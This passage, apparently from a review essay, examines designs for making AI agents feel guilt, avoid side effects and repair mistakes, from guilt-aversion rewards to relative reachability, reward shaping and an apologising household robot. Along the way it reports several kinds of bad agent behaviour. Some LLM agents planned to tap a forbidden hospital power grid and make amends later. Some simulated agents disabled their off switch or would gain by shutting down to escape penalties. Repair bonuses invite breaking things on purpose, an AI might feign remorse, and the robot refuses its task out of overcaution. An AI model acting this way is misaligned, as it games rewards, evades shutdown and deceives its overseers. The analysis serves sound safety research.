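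In a large population where everyone meets everyone, social guilt has the advantage over constant refusal when

γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c),

where Ω is the number of rounds. With these payoffs, the condition is γ + 11γₛ < 9. Guilt must also cost more than helping, or an agent would do better to pay for its guilt each time and go on refusing.

Once most agents are socially guilty, however, checking a partner's guilt wastes resources, and unconditionally guilty agents do better. Refusers then exploit and replace those agents, which gives social guilt the advantage again. Unconditional guilt never became established in these fully mixed populations because refusers beat it so easily.

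Guilt did better when agents had fixed neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues put 900 agents on a grid where each played with four neighbours and could copy one that scored higher. Guilty agents formed clusters in which they mostly met agents like themselves, which protected them from refusers. With b = 2 and little or no cost for checking, social guilt dominated for γ from about 1 to 8. In networks of 1,000 agents, where a few agents had many connections, unconditional guilt became common when b was 4.

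These results help explain when guilt can last, but are less informative about repairing mistakes. The model excludes accidental errors, so every refusal is deliberate. The guilty agent loses some of its payoff, but none of this goes to the partner it let down, who gains only from better treatment later. Social guilt would also be a poor rule for repair, because an agent that accidentally deletes a customer's photographs should restore them even if the customer has never apologised for their own mistakes.

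Social guilt also depends on telling whether a partner has really taken a penalty. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the study, says this would be hard with real systems because a chatbot gives up almost nothing by apologising, and a misaligned AI might feign remorse and then offend again.

### Charging an agent for a partner's disappointment

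Other researchers put guilt directly into the reward from which an agent learns. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent the reward

own reward − θ · max(0, what the partner was expected to get − what the partner got).

The weight θ scales the agent's penalty for letting its partner down. If the partner was expected to get 5 and received 2, the shortfall is 3. With θ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, so an agent that earned 4 learns as if it had earned 2.5. If the partner gets 5 or more, there is no penalty.

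The agent estimates the expected amount from its beliefs about how likely the partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. In one version, each earns 40 if both hunt stag and 20 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 30.

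Without guilt, two hunters who both hunt hare have no reason to change, because either would fall from 20 to 0 by switching to stag alone. Suppose each was expected to get 30. A hunter who stays with hare leaves the partner 10 short, so the hunter's reward is 20 − 10θ, where θ is the weight on guilt. A hunter who switches to stag gets 0 but leaves the partner with the full 30, so switching is better when θ is above 2. In the experiment θ was 200, and agents that updated their beliefs about what the partner expected learned to cooperate from lower starting probabilities than guilty agents that did not.

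The same formula can penalize an agent for its partner's decision. For example, an agent may think, after updating its beliefs, that its partner is 90% likely to hunt stag and that the partner thinks the same of it. The partner's expected payoff is then 35.3. If the agent hunts stag but the partner hunts hare, the partner gets 30. The agent has cooperated and earned nothing, yet at θ = 200 it receives a penalty of 1,060. It still learns to cooperate, since the penalty for hunting hare would have been 3,060. But if the penalty also triggered a repair, the agent would compensate the partner that had failed to cooperate.

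The formula can also miss real wrongs, because cheating a partner who expects to be cheated produces little or no guilt.

### A guilt weight from human data

Designers usually choose θ by hand. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (August 2026), Mehta and Shah tried to estimate it from human data instead. They used an existing dataset in which 40 participants chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with even odds. Sometimes participants chose only for themselves, sometimes they chose for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

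Mehta and Shah estimated how much each kind of result changed people's happiness. They defined guilt as the extra fall in happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used this difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight for two artificial agents playing a similar game. The agents took turns deciding for both. If the decider chose the lottery and the partner got less than its average payout, the decider lost 1.118 times the shortfall.

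They trained three other pairs of agents with weights chosen by hand, and compared how often each pair took the safe option.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118, from human data | 0.459 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 |

The agents with the human weight came closest to people, but this is weak evidence for the method. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so a 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes every weight in the table. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption. The units also don't match, because the estimate is in happiness points per bad result, but the game applies it to each point of lost payoff.

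Safe choices also rose with every increase in the weight, and Mehta and Shah tried nothing above 1.118. A slightly larger weight with no connection to human feelings might have matched people better. They trained each pair with only one random seed, so some of the difference between 0.398 and 0.459 could be chance.

The agents learned something closer to caution than to guilt. Suppose the lottery is equally likely to pay s above or s below its average. The partner then falls short by s half the time, so choosing the lottery brings the decider an expected penalty of ws/2, where w is the weight. The decider should take the lottery only if its average beats the safe payoff by more than that. At the typical s of 15, the margin is 8.4 points with the human weight and 7.5 with a weight of 1. Caution with someone else's money is often sensible, and it reduced the inequality between the agents, but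 it also lowered their combined earnings. The penalty for any particular choice still depends on how the lottery turned out.

### Language models with a stress hormone

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) used text to give language models artificial guilt. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power a turn. They could draw on a small shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt included a warning that using the grid would directly harm people. The agents could also talk, invite one another to meet, and transfer power.

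When an agent used the grid, a variable labelled "cortisol" rose to 10, then fell by one point a turn. While it was high, the agent's prompt included a sentence saying that the agent felt strong guilt. A second variable, "endorphin", rose when agents transferred power or gathered at the discussion table, and produced a message about satisfaction and connection to the group.

With both variables active, agents used the grid far less. They also apologised, called meetings and offered power to the others, which Mohammadi and Yavari describe as reparative behaviour that emerged without explicit instruction. But the cortisol message reads, "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake," so the agent was told that it had made a mistake and wanted to put it right. Inviting others and transferring power were already on the list of allowed actions, so the agent only had to choose among them.

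Mohammadi and Yavari tested whether the changing variables mattered by running other agents with a fixed instruction that described the same feelings in advance. The table gives the four agents' combined totals, averaged across runs, for the scenarios with the least and most starting power.

| Model and starting power | Grid uses, no guilt | Grid uses, fixed instruction | Grid uses, hormones | Transfers, fixed instruction | Transfers, hormones |
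|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, low | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, high | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 19.4 | 1.0 |

The hormones clearly helped Qwen when power was scarce. Elsewhere in the table the fixed instruction did about as well or better at reducing grid use, and it always produced more transfers. Most of the effect, including the offers of restitution, could therefore have come from the wording.

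Timing did affect how agents reasoned. Some that knew about the guilt beforehand planned to use the grid and make amends later. One planned to tap it, then relieve its guilt by giving power to another agent. The cortisol message appeared only after the act, which made this kind of planning harder, at least the first time.

In both versions, the agents made amends by offering power to one another, although the grid's users were the ones harmed. The simulation had no action that could return electricity to a hospital. This resembles the guilty person who wants to make up for wrongdoing with any good deed. Cortisol also fell over time whether or not the agent had made amends, so an agent could get rid of its guilt by waiting.

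### Remorse that never runs out

A proposal posted on an internet forum in 2025 describes a "remorse vector", a lasting internal signal that grows whenever the agent finds that another action would have served human values better. The larger the signal, the more the agent avoids actions likely to increase it. The post reports no experiments and gives no rule for reducing the signal after the agent repairs a mistake.

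Without such a rule, even an agent that made no mistakes would eventually be shut down, because the post suggests shutting an agent down when its remorse crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100, one action in 20 turns out badly through bad luck, and each bad result adds 10 points. Remorse then grows by 0.5 points per action on average and reaches the threshold after about 200 actions. An agent that had worked well for years would also have more remorse than a careless one installed last week.

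Letting remorse fade prevents this. If the agent loses a tenth of its remorse with each action, the average settles at about 5. But guilt for a deleted database then fades as readily as guilt for a bad spin. The cortisol variable has the same weakness. For a corrective drive, remorse should fall when the agent confirms that the damage is gone, or when a review finds that the agent was not at fault. Arkin and colleagues' unfinished post-mission review could have been used to determine fault.

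### Bad luck and lucky mistakes

To track errors, guilt should rise after a harmless mistake but not after a sound decision that turns out badly by chance.

| Design | Does guilt rise after a sound decision with bad luck? | Does guilt rise after a harmless mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical adaptor | Yes, if the damage exceeds the estimate | Only if someone criticises the robot |
| Evolutionary models | The model has no accidents | The model has no accidents |
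| Guilt-aversion reward | Yes, if the partner gets less than expected | No |
| Weight from human data | Yes, if the partner's lottery pays badly | No |
| Cortisol variable | No | Yes, if the mistake is using the grid |
| Remorse vector | Probably, if another action would have gone better | Probably not |

The designs that measure losses mostly get both cases wrong. The cortisol variable gets them right only because its designers decided in advance that one action was wrong, and it would not respond to any mistake they left out. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* comes closer to what a corrective drive needs. It defines "machine guilt" as an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations of the world after an error so that it doesn't repeat it.

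For the lottery, a designer could get closer by judging the choice instead of the result. The penalty would be

θ · max(0, partner's average payoff from the best option − partner's average payoff from the chosen option),

using only what the agent knew when it chose. Suppose the lottery pays 25 or 5, an average of 15. If the safe option pays 12, choosing the lottery brings no penalty even when the partner gets 5. If the safe option pays 18, choosing the lottery brings a penalty of 3θ even when the partner gets 25. The calculation is easy here because the agent knows the odds, which agents outside such games seldom do. It would also change only the agent's later choices, so a partner left with 5 after a bad decision would still need someone to make up the loss.

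## Penalties for side effects and the incentive to undo

Unlike the guilt penalties, a side-effect penalty can give an agent a reason to repair damage it has already done, because the penalty depends on the state of the world and can continue until the agent restores that state. A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that isn't part of its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking the vases. A reward for delivery alone doesn't protect the vases, and no designer can list everything else the agent should leave alone. Researchers have therefore tried penalizing change in general.

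### The penalised reward

Most proposals fit a formula set out by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

reward = task reward − λ · d(present state, baseline state).

The baseline state is the world against which the designer measures the agent's effects, d measures the distance between the two states, and λ sets how much that distance matters. Designers usually start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that this works only if some values of λ make the agent both safe and useful. As λ falls, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing harm, and the harm might be long-term and hard for the designers to foresee.

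The choice of distance affects what the agent does after its first mistake. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Once the agent has broken a vase, it can't get back at all, so the distance is at its maximum and breaking 99 more vases costs nothing extra. Such an agent has no reason to limit the damage. Krakovna and colleagues proposed "relative reachability" instead, which is the average over all states x of

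max(0, R(baseline; x) − R(present; x)).

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in x, smaller the longer it would take to get there, and 0 if it can never get there. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach and so adds to the penalty. This measure ignores improvements, whereas one that counts every change can penalize an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. The forum post *Worrying about the Vase* describes this problem.

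### Two versions of doing nothing

An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but then the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. The agent's task was to reach a square on the floor, and the sushi wasn't in its way. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because the diner would otherwise have eaten it, which could not be undone.

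This is a failure of attribution, because the agent treats the diner's meal as damage it has to prevent. Comparing the world with one in which the agent does nothing solves the problem, because the diner eats the sushi there too. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without a do-nothing baseline, and in none with one. When a neural network estimated the reward, the interference rate was 0.64 per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

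Researchers have mainly used two do-nothing baselines. The first, called inaction since the start, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The second, called inaction since the last step or the stepwise baseline, is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its actions except the latest.

Both baselines measure what the agent caused, whether or not it was a mistake. Saving a vase counts as an effect, just as breaking one does. Chance also makes it hard to measure what the agent caused. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. To judge the agent fairly, the baseline has to include the same visit by that person, not an average over possible visits. A simulator can replay the same random events, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

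Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. For an agent driving along a winding road, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel and crashing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and the baseline for its penalty is what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. In the baseline, the vase falls off the end of the belt and breaks, so the agent loses 0.1 for every step in which the vase is whole. If 20 steps remain, keeping the vase safe brings a penalty of 2 and a total of −1. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks two steps after the rescue, the penalty is 0.2 and the total is 0.8. Doing nothing gives a total of 0. The best plan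 is therefore to save the vase, collect the reward and then let the vase break.

Lowering the penalty doesn't solve this. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent receives 0.8 for keeping the vase and 0.98 for putting it back. As long as moving the vase doesn't itself reduce the reward, any positive penalty per step favours putting it back.

Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour in a small simulated world, where the agent received a reward of 50 for rescuing the vase and each episode lasted 20 steps. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each design. Relative reachability in the form given above, measured against inaction since the start, still led the agent to put the vase back. A version that ignored travel time and penalised only permanent losses avoided the problem. The agent could always return the vase to the belt, so the rescue brought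 no penalty to cancel. But that version would also impose no penalty for moving every file in an office to the wrong folder, provided the agent could move them back.

Researchers call this cancelling of one's own earlier effects offsetting. The stepwise baseline, which Alexander Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also explains, removes the incentive for it. Suppose the agent loses 0.3 each time it changes whether a vase will break. It loses 0.3 once for the rescue and finishes with 0.7. The safe vase is then part of the baseline, so leaving it alone carries no penalty, while putting it back carries another penalty of 0.3. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, the vase stayed safe under every penalty they tried with this baseline.

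### Leaving the door open

The stepwise baseline needs a forecast to catch delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. Designers therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one that begins with its latest action and one without it, and penalize the agent for the difference between them.

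The forecast penalizes the agent for delayed damage but gives it no reason to prevent that damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the forecast shows a broken vase and the agent receives a penalty of 0.3. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't cancel the first one.

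Suppose the store is worth 1 and closing the door takes time worth 0.01. Suppose also that, with inaction since the start as the baseline, the agent loses 0.1 for each of the five steps in which the vase lay broken. The totals for both examples are then as follows.

| What the agent does | Inaction since the start | Inaction since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rescued vase safe | −1 | 0.7 |
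| Puts it back on the belt | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Leaves the door open | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Closes the door | 0.99 | 0.39 |

Closing the door does so badly in the last column because it changes what happens to the vase a second time. A measure that ignores improvements would give 0.69, still below 0.7.

Comparing with inaction since the start works for the door but not the belt, while comparing with inaction since the last step works for the belt but not the door. Krakovna gives a more serious version of the door problem in a forum post that Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter. A car accelerates on a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car then does nothing, it will keep its speed and hit the pedestrian. The stepwise penalty penalises the car for this collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes, and then gives it no reason to brake.

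An agent that had leaked the salary spreadsheet would have the same problem. With the stepwise baseline, the exposed file is part of the baseline one step after the post, so the agent has no reason to delete it. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent has a reason to delete the post. But if it had sent the file correctly and collected its reward, it would have a reason to delete that message too.

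Lindner and colleagues suggest that the forecast could assume the agent follows its usual policy instead of doing nothing. An agent that always closed doors would then receive only a small penalty for opening one. However, once the door was open, the agent would already have benefited from the smaller penalty, and it could still avoid losing 0.01 by walking away without closing the door.

### Separating wanted from unwanted undoing

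According to Krakovna and colleagues, undoing an effect is desirable when the effect isn't part of the task's objective. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, so it should close the door afterward. It took the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking, so it should not put it back. People can easily tell these cases apart, but neither baseline contains information about the purpose of the task.

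Krakovna and colleagues suggest putting that information into the task reward. The designer would measure side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, and would reward the agent in every state where the task is complete, instead of once on completion. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 for each step in which the vase is safe. Keeping it safe for 20 steps gives a total of 18, while putting it back so that it breaks after two steps gives 1.8. The agent would still close the door when it goes to the store, because a broken vase at home isn't part of that task and would be penalized.

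Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also outweigh other harm. If the agent can keep the vase safe only by blocking a fire exit, at a penalty of 0.5 a step, it still gains 0.4 a step overall and keeps blocking the exit. They add that many tasks have no completed state to reward. A courier paid for each parcel, for example, never finishes the job.

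Their remaining objection is that the agent would acquire a new reason to avoid being switched off. If it receives a single reward for the rescue, it loses nothing by being shut down afterward. If it is rewarded at every step, a shutdown after five of the 20 steps loses it 15 × 0.9 = 13.5. It would gain by disabling the switch whenever doing so reduced its total reward by less than that. The baseline can create a similar problem even without the new reward. In one of the 2018 experiments, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. When the baseline was inaction since the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for every change left it alone.

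Krakovna's post also suggests restarting the do-nothing baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. This handles both examples. After the rescue, the baseline begins with a safe vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. On the way to the store, the agent hasn't earned a reward yet, so the baseline still begins in a house with a closed door. But the agent is no longer penalized for anything it did before its last reward. If it earned its reward at the store and then remembered that it had left the door open, it would have no reason to go home and close it. People often discover mistakes after being paid, so this is a serious weakness in a corrective drive.

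Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent would be allowed to undo any of its effects except those that follow from reaching its goal. This matches the intuition about the door and the belt. However, somebody has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state. The rule could also prevent the agent from repairing harm caused by completing its task. If the agent delivers a wardrobe to the right flat and the wardrobe blocks the only exit, the agent would have to leave the exit blocked, because the blockage follows from the delivery.

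Whether an agent should undo an effect also depends on the effect's age. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent should usually undo short-lived disturbances, like an open door, but that reversing old changes can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions based on them. An agent that discovers it gave a customer the wrong account number a year ago shouldn't simply change it, because the customer's employer may be paying wages into that account. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent plan a fixed number of steps at a time and compare its plan with doing nothing over the same period. It would have a reason to undo recent effects but would treat older ones as settled. This limits the harm from bad reversals, but an agent that leaked a file last month would have no reason to take it down.

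Lindner and colleagues called offsetting an unsolved problem in 2021, and nobody appears to have published a general solution since. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for the familiar reasons that this baseline penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. It therefore does not solve the open-door problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) still described the field as typically comparing an agent's effects with those of doing nothing.

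With language-model agents, by contrast, researchers usually examine side effects when evaluating the agents, for instance by having another model imitate the tools, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Can You Undo It?* (2026) covers classes that label an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed. An agent can learn from such labels that deleting a message is possible, but it still has to work out whether anyone wants the message deleted.

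### When paying for repair pays for damage

A designer might try to avoid the whole question of baselines by paying the agent a bonus whenever it repairs something. Suppose breaking a vase costs the agent d and mending it earns b. Breaking and mending a vase then yields

b − d.

If d = 1 and b = 1.5, the agent gains 0.5 each time, and after 100 rounds it has earned 50 without doing anything useful. The same problem arises with a language model that earns a bonus for correcting a wrong answer, since it can collect the bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

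Setting the repair bonus b below the damage penalty d helps only if the designer detects damage as reliably as repairs. An agent can cause damage unnoticed and then repair it where the designer can see. If the designer notices a fraction p of the damage but rewards every repair, the agent gains b − pd on average each time it breaks and repairs something. With d = 1, b = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it gains 0.3 per round, even though the bonus is smaller than the penalty.

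Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into a version of this problem in the 1990s when they trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few steps on a line. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. A step forward gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1, so the cyclist gains 1 per round trip and can collect more reward by never reaching the goal.

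Adding rewards like these to steer what an agent learns is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Riding forward earns an extra 3 and riding back loses an extra 3, so a round trip reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

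The proof rests on how F affects the long-run value of each action. When an agent adds up its future rewards, every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Only the potential of the present state remains. If Q(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn after taking action a in state s, the shaped value is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action available in state s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary, because any other added reward can make an agent prefer a worse policy in some environment.

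For repair, let the potential Φ be minus the damage, so a whole vase has a potential of 0 and a broken one has a potential of −10. With γ = 1, breaking the vase gives a reward of −10 and mending it gives 10, so the cycle nets zero. With γ = 0.9, breaking it gives 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and mending it on the next step gives 0 + 10 = 10. The reward for mending comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the cycle again nets zero.

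Because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can't create a motive for repair that the task reward lacks. When γ is 1, the theorem also requires the final state to have a potential of zero. An agent that breaks the vase loses 10, but it gets the 10 back when the episode ends, even if it has repaired nothing, because the potential rises from −10 to 0. Shaping can help an agent learn sooner to repair the vase, but only if the original reward already makes the repair worthwhile.

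A designer who wants the agent to care about the damage has to withhold that last refund. *All’s Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 paper by Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, studies penalties of this kind and proves that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel write it, the charge at each step is γ times the new distance from the baseline minus the old distance. If the agent starts at the baseline, these charges add up to

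γᵀ · (distance from the baseline at the end),

where T is the number of steps. Breaking and mending a vase still nets zero, but breaking it and walking away now costs something. In the researchers' simulated grid worlds, agents with such penalties avoided side effects and still completed their tasks.

However, this rule does not penalize temporary damage. An agent that deletes a customer's photographs at step 1 and restores them at step 99 of 100 receives the same penalty as one that never touched them. Discounting also reduces the penalty for permanent damage. With γ = 0.99, damage of 10 that remains after 100 steps incurs a penalty of only about 3.7 when discounted to the start. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent can still reduce its final distance from that baseline by putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

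A designer can discourage delay by penalizing an agent for damage at every step until it is repaired, with no reward for the repair itself. If a broken vase carries a penalty of h per step, an agent that mends it after n steps receives a total penalty of nh, so it can't gain by breaking things and does better to mend them quickly. But ending the episode also stops the penalty, so an agent facing a long and difficult repair might do better to shut itself down. The designer can prevent this by adding a final penalty for whatever damage remains, provided someone else can measure it after the agent has shut down.

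## A simulated household robot that apologises and changes its behaviour

Designers who use side-effect penalties have to decide in advance which changes to penalise. An agent could instead learn from the person it works for, by apologising when that person is upset and then acting differently. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first agent to do this by itself. It is a simulated robot that chooses actions using a table of learned values, so it is far simpler than today's language-model agents. But it carries out every step from receiving a complaint to changing its behaviour, and its failures are easy to trace.

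The design is called Act-Assess-Apologise. The robot takes an action, then checks whether the user has reacted badly and whether its own recent behaviour could be the cause. If so, it apologises and changes its priorities before acting again.

### Three aims that conflict

The robot works in a living room drawn as a grid. Its task is to collect some rubbish and return home, which earns 50 points, minus 1 for every step. It should also avoid leaving a table out of place or running over the cat's tail. Each failure loses the robot 50 points, and it keeps a separate score for each aim. Harland and colleagues used two layouts of the room. In both, the robot can't finish its task without either moving the table or disturbing the cat. It's easier to avoid the cat in the first layout and the table in the second.

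The robot ranks its options using a threshold for each aim. It first compares the options' scores for the task, ignoring any points above the task's threshold. If they tie, it compares their scores for the table in the same way, and then for the cat. If they still tie, it compares the full scores in the same order. Setting an aim's threshold to the lowest possible score removes that aim from the first round, because every option meets the threshold.

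Suppose the robot has three options in the second layout, with these scores:

| Option | Task | Table | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the cat's tail | 47 | 0 | −50 |
| Push past the table | 20 | −50 | 0 |
| Stay still until time runs out | −999 | 0 | 0 |

With all thresholds at their lowest, the robot drives over the cat's tail because that scores best on the task. If the user objects, the robot apologises, which raises the cat's threshold from −50 to 0. Driving over the tail no longer meets the threshold, so the robot pushes past the table instead. It doesn't need retraining because it was trained beforehand with all eight combinations of high and low thresholds, and the apology only changes which learned policy it follows.

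### How the robot assigns blame

The robot treats itself as at fault when the user becomes upset just after a known bad state arises. For example, if the user becomes upset as the robot runs over the cat's tail, the robot apologises for disturbing the cat. It uses a template to acknowledge the harm and state what it will do differently.

In the experiment, the simulated user became upset only about things the robot had done, and the robot could read the user's mood perfectly. Harland and colleagues therefore did not test false alarms, in which the robot apologises for something the user didn't mind. These could matter a great deal, because later apologies do not overwrite the priorities set by earlier ones, and nothing else lowers those priorities. Suppose that in 2% of episodes a phone call upsets the user just as the robot moves the table. After 50 episodes, there is a 64% chance that the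 robot has apologised for moving the table at least once, after which it would keep protecting the table.

Harland and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the user whether an apology was justified, and that it could also consider the times when it moved the table and nobody objected. *Adaptive Alignment*, a follow-up by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, proposes a framework for adjusting an agent's policy as people's preferences shift.

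The rule can also miss real mistakes. A user who comes home an hour later and finds the table in the wrong place would get no apology, because the bad state is no longer new. If the user doesn't care about the cat, the robot can run over the cat's tail every day without correcting anything. The drive responds to complaints, so it can miss harm that the user doesn't notice or care about.

### What changed after the apologies

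Harland and colleagues trained ten copies of the robot for each layout. They ran each copy for ten episodes without apologies, ten with them, and ten more to see whether its behaviour had changed. They repeated this for each of the eight starting combinations of thresholds and for users with different sensitivities.

| Layout | What upsets the user | Apology accuracy | Apologies | Behaviour afterwards |
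|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Table | 94% | 345 | Displaced the table less, but often failed to finish the task |
| First | Cat | 9% | 86 | Disturbed the cat slightly less |
| First | Both | 40% | 345 | Displaced the table less, but disturbed the cat more |
| Second | Table | 24% | 12 | Stopped displacing the table, which it had rarely done |
| Second | Cat | 99% | 78 | Almost stopped disturbing the cat, but displaced the table |
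| Second | Both | 99% | 800 | Disturbed the cat in every episode |

The two lowest figures understate the robot's accuracy because they are averages over all eight starting combinations, with those in which the robot never apologised counted as 0%. Excluding those combinations raises the 9% to about 18% and the 24% to 95%. The 99% for the user who cared only about the cat already excludes one such combination. Even so, 18% is poor for a robot that could read the user's mood perfectly. Harland and colleagues think this was probably because training had produced less consistent behaviour in the first layout.

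The design worked best in the second layout with the user who cared only about the cat. From most starting points, each copy ran over the cat's tail, apologised once, and did not do it again. For every user with a single sensitivity, the improvement in what that user cared about was statistically significant.

Some improvements made things worse for the cat. In the first layout, after robots apologised to a user who cared only about the table, they disturbed the cat more often from half of the starting points. Because that user wouldn't complain about the cat, the robots had no reason to correct the new harm.

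### Eight hundred apologies

The robot did worst at changing its behaviour with a user who cared about both the table and the cat. In the second layout, it ran over the cat's tail, apologised, and did the same thing in the next episode. All ten copies of the robot apologised in all ten episodes for each of the eight starting combinations, a total of 800 apologies. In almost all of them, the robot had correctly identified why the user was upset.

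An accurate apology doesn't show that an agent can do better. The robot compares its options by their effect on the table first and on the cat second, so once both thresholds are high, it rejects the route past the table. Staying still would satisfy both thresholds, but the robot had not learned to do that in this layout, so it had no better policy to switch to and kept driving over the cat's tail.

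When the robot apologises again for something it has already prioritised, the template has it tell the user that it can't improve any further. This is more honest than another promise, but it leads to no further action. A better corrective drive would make the robot respond to the second complaint by handing the decision to the user, for instance by asking them to move the cat or choose which aim matters more.

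### The robot that stopped working

In the first layout, many robots avoided moving the table by abandoning their task. Some repeated a useless action for 1,000 steps until the episode ended, while others found a very slow route. Among robots that started with a high threshold for the task, apologising to the user who cared about the table reduced the share that completed the task satisfactorily by 70 percentage points.

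Harland and colleagues want an agent to give up its task when continuing would cause serious harm. That is reasonable for a hospital robot that would have to roll over a patient's oxygen tube. In the living room, however, the robot overcorrects by refusing to work, because it leaves all the rubbish on the floor to avoid moving a table that it could put back.

The robot couldn't tell these cases apart. Its thresholds were either on or off, and the penalty was 50 points for both kinds of harm, so it had no measure of how serious a complaint was. The experiment also made idling look better than it would in a real home. The program could have simulated a user who became upset after 50 steps, but none of the users in the experiment cared how long the robot took.

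### Reform without repair

In the review *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) distinguish reform, which means resolving not to repeat an offence, from repair, which means counteracting its effects. In their example, a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at his phone reforms by putting the phone away and repairs the harm by replacing the book.

The living-room robot's apology changes only how it behaves afterwards and doesn't put a displaced table back. The robot can cancel the penalty for displacing the table by moving it back, but its ordinary rewards give it that incentive whether or not it apologises. Harland and colleagues limited the robot to one apology per episode because the bad state remains after an apology and could prompt another. The robot can't undo running over the cat's tail, but a real one could tell the owner so that somebody checks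 the cat for injuries.

### What people make of a robot's apology

Most research on machine apologies has measured trust. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert analysed 22 studies and found that apologies don't always restore trust after a robot makes a mistake, as reported in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025).

Some newer experiments include repair. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people assembled puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up. The robot then either carried on silently; apologised vaguely and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing; or explained the mistake, apologised and corrected it itself.

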